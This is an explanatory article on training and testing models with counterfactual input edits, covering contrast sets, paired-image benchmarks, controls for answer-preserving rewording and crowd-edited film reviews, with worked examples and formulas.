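# Training models to track evidence with counterfactual input edits

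## Evidence, priors and minimally edited inputs

Training on counterfactual input edits is a machine learning method for making a model base its answers on evidence, the material it receives with a question. The evidence may be a passage of text, a photograph, an X-ray or a document that a search engine returned. Models can often answer well without it, because many questions have a usual answer. A model's prior is the answer it would give without the evidence, which may come from base rates, the wording of the question or memorised facts. A counterfactual edit changes an input to what it would have been if one relevant fact were different. For example, the dog in a photograph becomes a cat, or a date in a passage moves by ten years. The edit is minimal if it changes only what is needed to make a different answer correct. Because the question, topic and style are the same in both versions,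 a model trained on both, each with its own correct answer, cannot use those features to tell them apart.

### Right nine times in ten without looking

If the correct answer is "yes" for 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, each about a different photograph, a model that always answers "yes" scores 90% without using the photographs. Suppose each question is then paired with a copy whose photograph has been edited so that the correct answer reverses. Of the 200 inputs, 100 now have the answer "yes" (90 originals and 10 edited copies) and 100 have the answer "no". The always-yes model therefore scores 50%, getting exactly one input in each pair right.

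| Policy | Original 100 questions | All 200 inputs | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the photograph half the time, otherwise "yes" | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Reads the photograph every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first and third policies differ by five points on the original questions and by fifty on pairs. A policy that ignores the photograph and draws its two answers independently gets at most a quarter of the pairs right on average. If it says "yes" with probability *p*, it gets both answers right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when the policy answers by coin toss.

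A real dataset had a similar problem. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular set of questions about photographs, written by people who were looking at the pictures. People mostly ask about what they can see, so answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. Evening out the overall number of "yes" and "no" answers would not have helped much, because the wording still gave the answer away: "yes" was correct for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the data question by question, paying crowd workers to pick a similar photograph with a different answer for each one. These were real photographs, not edited ones. Workers found no suitable match for 22% of the questions, and about 9% of the matches turned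 out to have the same answer as the original. Even so, the accuracy of the best of the three models tested fell from 60.4% on the original data to 54.2% on the balanced data. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used a similar set of paired scenes with yes-or-no questions and found that guessing the most common answer was right about half the time but never for both scenes in a pair, as in the table's first row.

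Text datasets have similar regularities. In one large collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the first sentence implies the second. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes such patterns as systematic gaps in the data. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which leaves the same gaps in both, so a model that exploits them still scores well on the test set.

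### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

An edit to an input can change the correct answer or preserve it. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tested chat systems with both kinds of edit. Turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee" is an answer-changing edit, and a model that gives both sentences the same reply responds too little to the change. Turning "She bought a bike" into "She purchased a bicycle" is an answer-preserving edit, so a model that changes its reply responds too much.

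Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) put the same distinction in causal terms in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. They describe an answer-changing edit as one that changes the label while holding every other cause of the text constant. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. The edit leaves such a feature unchanged, so a model that relies on it alone must get one of the two versions wrong.

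Recent models still show both failures. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found too little response in sixteen vision-language models, which take images together with text. It used generated pictures of familiar things, then edited the number of some part, for instance giving a rabbit four ears. The models counted correctly on 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the edited ones, while people managed 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave exactly the usual number, so poor counting does not explain the drop. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Recognising the subject in the picture was apparently enough to bring up the memorised count, so a prior can enter through the image as well as through the words.

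*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond too much to edits that should not change the answer, by adding typos, stray spaces and paraphrases to standard test questions. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the edits kept all the information needed to answer. Average performance still fell by as much as about 21%, and a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

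Fixing one failure can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) found that making image classifiers robust to tiny, meaningless changes made them worse at detecting small changes that did alter the correct label, as judged by humans. A training method that raises sensitivity therefore needs testing on both kinds of edit.

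### Measuring use of the evidence

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines three measurements for models that read pathology slides, and all three recur in this work.

The blind score is a model's accuracy with the evidence removed or blanked, which estimates what the prior achieves by itself. It can be high. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from four leading models of the time on six standard tests, and the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. A small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray test without the X-rays, beat radiologists on unseen questions by more than 10% on average. The blind score also depends on how the experimenter blinds the model. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A high blind score does not show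 whether the model uses the image when it has one.

Paired sensitivity measures how far the model's answer probabilities move between the two inputs of a pair:

$$\text{Sens} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y} \left| p_\theta(y \mid x_A, q) - p_\theta(y \mid x_B, q) \right|\right]$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two inputs, $q$ is the question they share, $y$ runs over the possible answers, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over pairs. The sum is the L1 distance between the two answer distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if the model assigns probability 1 to one answer for $x_A$ and to a different answer for $x_B$.

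Directional accuracy is the share of changes in the right direction among pairs on which the model's answer changes. With more than two options, Zhang and colleagues also require one of the two answers to be correct for $x_A$. Changes unrelated to the evidence go in the right direction half the time, so chance is 50%.

A sensitivity measure that ignores direction can mislead badly. Suppose that one photograph in each of 100 pairs contains a dog and one is brighter, but brightness is unrelated to which has the dog. A model gives "yes, there is a dog" a probability of 0.95 on the brighter photograph and 0.05 on the darker. Its paired sensitivity is |0.95 − 0.05| + |0.05 − 0.95| = 1.8, close to the maximum. But the model has learned to respond to brightness, so its answer changes on all 100 pairs and in the right direction on only about 50, which gives a directional accuracy of about 50%. It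 also gets both photographs right in about half the pairs, twice the rate expected from random guessing, so a pair score would overstate its ability too. Zhang and colleagues point out that differences in staining could have the same effect in pathology.

The opposite case is a model that says "yes" with probability 0.9 when there is a dog and 0.7 when there is none. Its sensitivity is 0.4, but its answer never changes, so there are no changes from which to compute directional accuracy. The dog affects the output, but too weakly to overcome the prior.

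### Three ways into training

The simplest way to use an edited input is to add it to the training set with its new label, which produces counterfactually augmented data. Standard training penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the correct answer. On the original 100 questions, a model that ignores the photographs does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9, for an average penalty of 0.33 (in natural logarithms). Once every question has its twin, such a model can do no better than a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69, and a model must use the photographs to get a lower penalty. The method's weak point is the editing. Feder and colleagues warn that people asked to rewrite sentences without negation may settle on some other habitual phrasing, which then becomes a new spurious feature.

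A second route goes through preference pairs, two options of which training should make the model favour one. The standard account of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer $y$ to an input $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

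The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers can fit a separate network, a reward model, to human choices in this way and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate network. Their method, DPO, minimises

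$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(x, y_w) - g(x, y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad g(x, y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \,|\, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \,|\, x)}$$

In this loss, $y_w$ is the preferred answer to the input $x$, $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recorded preferences, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the same model from before this stage. The score $g$ compares the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer, and is positive when the model in training assigns the higher one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by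 more than that of the dispreferred one.

That formula doesn't require the model to use evidence. If "yes" is the preferred answer for 90 of 100 inputs, a model can lower the loss by favouring "yes" for every input. One fix is to compare the same answer under two inputs, training the model to make "yes" more likely with the original photograph than with the edited one. Any preference for "yes" that doesn't depend on the photograph then adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels. Zhang and colleagues prove this for pairs of slides that share a question and a cancer type. Niu and Bansal used a simpler, related method in 2018, which penalized the model whenever adding a negation to the input did not make the original reply sufficiently less likely.

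The third place for an edit is inside a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. If the score depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a careful reading. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in models that search for documents. Such an agent can settle on an answer from memory, search only to confirm it, and still receive full reward. The paper's method computes the likelihood of the agent's next step with the retrieved text visible and again with it masked, then rewards the difference. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) applies a similar test to images by covering the region that a response relied on. The effect on the score can be large. In one case from *Evidence-RL* (2026), two responses both gave the correct count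 of four, but the one that depended on the image scored 0.78 and the other scored 0.11.

Unlike the twins described above, masking removes evidence without making another answer correct. It can show that a response depends on the evidence, but not that the response uses the evidence correctly. Guo and colleagues keep a reward for the correct final answer alongside masking.

### When a prior is knowledge

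Training the prior away altogether would be a mistake. Suppose 2 in 100 patients have a disease, and a mark on a scan is ten times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. A patient with the mark then has a 17% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where half the patients have it, the same mark indicates a 91% chance, so a doctor who ignored the base rate would misread the scan. Zhang and colleagues call diagnosis "inherently Bayesian" for this reason. Their test keeps the 41% of questions that a text-only model could answer, and they report the blind score next to the accuracy.

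Using a model in a new place is often what makes its prior harmful. Feder and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns diagnoses from the records of several hospitals, which differ both in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. The classifier picks up formatting marks that identify the hospital and therefore indicate its base rate. This stops working when the classifier is used at a hospital that was not in its training data.

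### How far the sensitivity reaches

A model that has learned to respond to edited inputs may have learned to use evidence, or only to spot the editor's habits. We can tell which by testing at four levels how far the new sensitivity generalizes.

The test closest to training uses new examples with the same type of edit, such as new sentences with an added negation. A model can pass it with a narrow trick. The next test uses a new type of edit. For example, a model trained on negations is tested on changed numbers, or one trained on replaced objects is tested on objects in a different position. Even closely related types of edit can produce different behavior. In *CounterCount*, models with no special training gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of pictures with a part added. Out-of-distribution tests go further and use new datasets, with other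 sources and other writers. Failing any of these tests is informative, but passing is weaker evidence than it looks because no one can label every input near a given example, as Gardner and colleagues say of their own expert-edited tests.

The last level is unedited inputs, the ordinary questions the model is meant to answer. Training only on matched pairs can make these answers less accurate, because "yes" and "no" are equally common in the pairs. If the model applies that 50% base rate in the clinic, where 2 in 100 patients are ill, it will estimate a 91% chance of illness from the mark on the scan when the correct figure is 17%.

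## Contrast sets: test examples edited by experts

Most of these tests need edited inputs with known answers. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed that the researchers who build a dataset should write these inputs themselves, by changing items from their test set slightly by hand, usually so that a different answer becomes correct. The researchers would then publish the edited items with the original test. An original item and its edited variants form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing language datasets, and in most cases the researchers who had built the dataset did the editing.

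### The definition and two examples

The formal definition starts from one test input $x$, called the pivot. Let $d$ be a measure of distance between inputs, and let $y'$ be the correct answer for an input $x'$. The local decision boundary around the pivot consists of every input closer to it than some small distance $\epsilon$, together with the correct answers:

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

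A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this collection, usually chosen so that $y'$ differs from the pivot's own answer. If $\hat{y}(x')$ is the model's answer, the model passes the set only if

$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets that a model passes. In the reported scores, a model passes a set only if it also gets the pivot right. The definition of a contrast set uses a distance $d$ and a threshold $\epsilon$, but Gardner and colleagues never gave either a numerical form for text. They relied on the editors' judgment of what counts as a small change.

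In MATRES, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide which of two events in a news story came first. In one item, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. Another dataset, BoolQ, pairs yes-or-no questions from Google searches with paragraphs from Wikipedia. According to one paragraph, every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The editors changed the question from "Does the president live in the White House?" to "Did George Washington live in the White House?"

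The MATRES edit changes the evidence, while the BoolQ edit changes only the question. A model could therefore answer both BoolQ versions correctly from American history learned in training, without reading the paragraph. The BoolQ edit helps detect models that ignore the question rather than models that ignore the evidence.

### What the edits cost and what they found

Gardner and colleagues say each edit took one to three minutes on average for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. The times for seven datasets in the table are total hours divided by the number of edits, so they include checking. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but those for DROP and Quoref give partial credit for overlapping words.

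| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 7 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 4 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 10–15 |
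| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 3 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1 |
| Quoref | Reading with pronouns to resolve | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 3 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1 |

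Each dataset had its own model, at or near the best available in 2020, and every model scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items. The consistency figures are harder to compare across datasets because the sets differ in size. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the sets that contain one yes-or-no question and one edit, but only about 2% of BoolQ's sets, which average almost five edits each.

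The grammar dataset, UD English, shows most clearly what consistency adds to accuracy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The parser was right about 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits but got both right in 17.3% of pairs, so it got exactly one right in 76%. A parser that ignored everything after "with" would also get exactly one right, because it would make the same choice both times. The same parser design had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, where sentences that share their first few words are too rare to reveal this behavior.

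To test whether the edited items were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four of the datasets themselves, with nobody answering items they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on the film reviews and 3.0 on ROPES, while the models' scores fell by 9.6 and 15.2. On Quoref their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions probably explain some of that drop.

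The editors noted what they changed, so the scores can also be split by edit type. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 where the editors had added a reasoning step and 47.3 where they had changed the order of events. The original questions about order usually followed the order of the passage, so a model could do well by assuming that events happened in the order the passage mentioned them. The edits that broke this pattern produced the lowest scores, though they made up only about 25 of the 100.

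### Why the sets stayed out of training

Gardner and colleagues used the contrast sets only for testing, warning that training on similar sets could teach a model new simple rules that happen to work. For instance, about a quarter of the MATRES edits changed a word such as "once" or "before". A model trained on hundreds of these edits could learn to rely on such words and do well on a test by the same editors without having learned much about time. The editors also worked without seeing any model's answers, because the answers might have drawn them toward that model's weaknesses.

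Gaps in the edits also matter more in training than in testing. A test that covers only a few kinds of change can still be useful, but a model trained on those edits can keep using its prior for the kinds they leave out. Covering more kinds takes more edits, and making 100,000 at one to three minutes each would take 1,700 to 5,000 hours. Researchers who wanted to train on edited text therefore hired crowd workers.

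The original sets are still in use. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite of tests for language models based on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the BoolQ and IMDb sets to measure robustness. For BoolQ it reports ordinary accuracy, which loses the advantage of pairing examples. The sets have also been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Pairs of images

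With images, it is easy to keep the question fixed and change only the evidence. *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two photographs with two questions so that changing either the photograph or the question alone changes the answer. The photographs are real and unedited. To find similar photographs, the researchers used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a text fits an image, and looked for pairs whose captions the models mixed up. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and the researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question.

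Question accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly for both photographs, and group accuracy is the share of groups in which it gets all four combinations of question and photograph right. Random guessing scores 25% on question accuracy and 6.3% on group accuracy. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, did no better than chance on group accuracy even after training on the questions and answers from half of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 answered 86.1% of the individual combinations correctly but only 55.1% of the groups, compared with 92.1% of the groups for people. GPT-4o got 39.6% of the groups right.

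*NaturalBench* also shows why models fail. Suppose a model chooses between answers $a_0$ and $a_1$ to question $q$ about image $i$, and picks $a_0$ whenever

$$P(a_0 \mid q, i) - P(a_1 \mid q, i) > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is normally zero. The researchers moved it separately for each pair of photographs until the model gave a different answer to each. GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and that of LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, from 38.6% to 86.2%. Some of the gain is automatic, since a guesser who must give two different answers is right half the time instead of a quarter. But 94% is far above half. The models mostly did favor the correct answer more strongly for the photograph it fitted, and a general leaning toward one answer hid the difference. Moving the threshold is no remedy in ordinary use, where a model has one photograph and no partner to compare it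 with. (Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own pairs also raised scores.)

Real photographs carry no traces of editing, but two of them always differ in more than the one relevant fact. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) used edited images instead in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, tests models on 1,469 altered images: objects with a part missing, animals with the wrong number of wings, changed logos, everyday objects in unusual colors, and brain scans in which the tumor region comes from a different type of MRI. For each image they recorded the correct answer and the answer that the prior suggests, so they could count how often a model gave the prior's answer instead of the correct one. They then showed the model the original and altered images together, without revealing which was which, and asked it to compare them.

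| Model | Original alone | Altered alone | Altered alone: answer follows prior | Both images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | 31.7% |

Nearly all the wrong answers on altered images followed the prior. Showing the original image alongside the altered one helped seven of the eight models tested and made Gemma-3-12B worse, but even the best result, from GPT-5, was only 54.5%. Scores fell on detecting missing parts and rose in the other four domains. Models evidently don't always use the relevant difference, even when they are shown both images.

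These error rates come from older models and a deliberately hard test, in which the prompts stated the usual fact before asking about the image. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on ordinary images and on images that defy common sense. On yes-or-no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% on the odd images and 87.7% on the ordinary ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 63.7% on the odd images and 93.3% on the ordinary ones. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini scored about seven points lower on the odd images than on the ordinary ones.

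Image generators made or edited many of the pictures in PriVE-Bench, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave artifacts. A model might then fail because of the artifacts rather than because it relies on prior knowledge that birds have two wings. Accuracy on altered images alone doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

### The missing control

Edited text has the same problem, and a dispute about medical models shows how much it can matter. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite descriptions of patients. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others added hedges such as "maybe", or exclamations and words like "really". All the edits were meant to be answer-preserving. Four language models and a group of medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed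 tests or other resources. The association between answers before and after the edits was stronger for the students than for the models, and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Compared to What?* that swapping a patient's gender also changes the wording, and that models react to wording changes in general. They swapped the gender in 919 medical exam questions where it was irrelevant, and a small reasoning model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, altering about as much of the text, the model changed 14.1%. For a larger model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

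Their test subtracts the effect of rewording case by case. For a description $p_i$, with an edited version $p_i'$ and a paraphrase $p_i''$, they compute

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two versions of the text. The edit has an effect of its own only if the average of $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero. The paraphrase must change about as many words as the edit does, because longer changes have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of the text they altered from 5% to 60%, the share of answers about managing at home that changed rose from 6% to 14%.

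They applied this approach to the MedPerturb descriptions with two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Five were significant. All five involved the expressive language edits, the smaller model and two of the questions, so they amount to two effects measured in several ways. None of the gender edits had a significant effect. Controlling for random variation in repeated answers to the same question was not enough. The effects exceeded that variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when compared with the effects of paraphrases.

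The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. In short professional biographies, making the subject a woman reliably lowered the odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse", but rarely changed the final answer. However, the medical reanalysis used only 100 descriptions and could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have altered the clinical meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

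Yang and colleagues did not retest the students, so models may still be less steady than clinicians for reasons unrelated to gender. But the original evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, a measure of association that is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. A model that orders tests for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer scores 0.056 (in natural units), while a student who orders them for half the patients and changes one answer in five scores 0.19 and so looks steadier.

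In a contrast set, each answer-changing edit needs a matched answer-preserving edit. Suppose one model always uses the passage, but any rewording makes 14% of its answers wrong. Another is unaffected by rewording but answers from its prior on 14% of the edited passages. Both models would fail on about 14% of the answer-changing edits, so accuracy on those edits alone can't distinguish the two problems.

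| Model | Original | Reworded, same answer | Edited, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage, unsettled by rewording | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Unaffected by rewording, sometimes uses its prior | 100% | 100% | 86% |

An ordinary contrast set gives the two models the same score, and they differ only in the middle column. Gardner and colleagues' check on themselves doesn't fill this gap, because people can easily handle a rewording that would cause a model to make a mistake. The control should start from the same item, change about as much of it, and come from the same editor or software, and a person should confirm that the answer still holds. For a picture of a bird with an extra wing, the control could be the same bird with two wings and a branch added behind it by the same image generator.

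The control matters more when a model has been trained on edited passages, because the model may learn to change its answer whenever a passage looks edited. Its score on answer-changing edits would then rise while its score on the matched rewordings fell.

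## Film reviews and sentence pairs edited by crowd workers

In 2019 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label became correct. They trained models on the originals and rewrites together. They released the data with their paper, *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, and several later training methods use it.

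Researchers had already trained models on edited text to reduce gender bias. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, added copies of training texts with the gendered words swapped, so that "The doctor ran because he is late" also appeared with "she". One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. The pronoun refers to the doctor in both versions, so the edit is answer-preserving and teaches the model to ignore gender. In one system it cut the measured link between gender and occupation by 66%, with almost no change in accuracy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, developed the same idea independently. On their harder sentences, a system scored 27.2 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the occupation. Gender swapping, together with anonymized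 names and less biased word representations, reduced the gap to 2.1 points.

Software can swap "he" for "she" from a list of words. Turning a bad review into a good one took a writer.

### The editing job

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a text and a new label. They were instructed to make a few edits to the text so that the new label was accurate, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily.

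Kaushik and colleagues took reviews from IMDb, left out the longest fifth, and drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers rewrote each review. The researchers read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and picked one accepted rewrite at random for each original. Sixty reviews had no acceptable rewrite, which left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a dataset in which each pair has a premise and a hypothesis. A label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Workers rewrote the premise to fit each of the other two labels, and then did the same with the hypothesis, so each original pair gained four variants. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data, which left 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones.

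A rewrite paid 65 cents and a check 15 cents, and the whole study cost $10,778. In the pilot, workers took about five minutes per review. Three of the edits show how little had to change:

| Original | Edited | Change of label |
|---|---|---|
| The world of Atlantis "is fantastic" | It "is supposed to be fantastic" | Positive to negative |
| One of the "worst" scenes in a sports film, 3 stars out of 10 | One of the "wildest" scenes, 8 stars | Negative to positive |
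| Premise: an elderly woman in a crowd is pushing a wheelchair. Hypothesis: there is an elderly woman in a crowd. | The premise now has "an elderly person" | Implied to left open |

Most texts have more than one possible minimal edit. When two workers edited the same review, they both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. The overlap fell from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest. Some edits were strange. One worker made the hypothesis "A tall person on a bike" true by turning a woman's cycling competition into one "for people above 7 ft".

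### Results on the reviews

The table gives the percentage of reviews that three kinds of model classified correctly. The support vector machine (SVM) adds up a weight for each word. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the text in both directions, and BERT is a larger network already trained on a lot of other text. All three are now old technology, so the scores are of historical interest.

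| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
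| 19,000 originals and 1,707 rewrites | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

(The paper's text gives 81.7% for the Bi-LSTM trained on both and tested on originals. Its results table gives 81.5%.)

When trained only on original reviews, the SVM and the Bi-LSTM classified edited reviews only slightly better than chance. Training the Bi-LSTM on 19,000 originals raised its accuracy on edited reviews to only 68.0%, while training it on 1,707 originals and their rewrites raised it to 92.0%. Adding the same rewrites to the 19,000 originals gave 79.5%, probably because more than nine in ten originals then had no matching rewrite.

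BERT's accuracy fell by only 5.2 points on edited reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest the spurious patterns in film reviews may not have held in the larger body of text BERT was pretrained on. Training BERT on the paired data instead of an equal number of original reviews lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 on edited ones. The test had only 488 reviews of each kind, so the 1.7-point drop could be due to chance.

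The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, produced both the edited test reviews and the training rewrites. A harder test used Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Models trained on paired data did better than models trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 65.9% to 82.7%. But these test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on balanced sets with a somewhat different Bi-LSTM, whose gain on Amazon was 2.5 points, compared with 16.8 in the earlier test. BERT gained 3.3 points on the balanced Amazon set.

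### Why a pair cancels the genre

The SVM trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romantic" as one of the most positive, although both describe a genre. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 original reviews, 80 of them negative. Workers reverse the verdict of each review but have no reason to remove the word, so the rewrites containing "horror" are 80 positive and 20 negative. The combined set then has 100 of each, and the word no longer predicts the verdict. Words that express the verdict, such as "worst", still predict it because the workers replace them.

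The same count explains why training on the rewrites alone is no better than training on the originals alone. In the rewrites, 80% of the "horror" reviews are positive, so the model learns the opposite bias. This would explain the Bi-LSTM's 62.5% accuracy on original reviews.

It also explains why collecting more originals helps so little. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that no single word should predict the label of a text by itself. They then imagine a writer who throws away a fraction $r$ of the examples in which a word appears with an unexpected label. With two labels, the probability of the expected label given the word becomes

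$$P(\text{expected label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.75$, the probability is 80%, as in the "horror" example. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger dataset from the same source has the same bias.

To check that the unedited words carried such clues, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited words from the original training reviews, which left text that fitted either verdict. A Bi-LSTM trained on the remaining text still classified 60.2% of complete original reviews correctly.

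The cancellation may not hold for a model that can recognize rewrites, because it could learn that "horror" is a bad sign in originals and a good sign in rewrites. The researchers trained BERT to tell the two apart, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the editing left traces a model could use. BERT could combine the word with whether the review was a rewrite, but the SVM could not, since it only adds up separate word weights.

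### Answering without the premise

In SNLI, the premise is the evidence for the label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis must predict the label without evidence. A Bi-LSTM trained on 500,000 hypotheses without their premises correctly labeled 69.0% of the original test pairs, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

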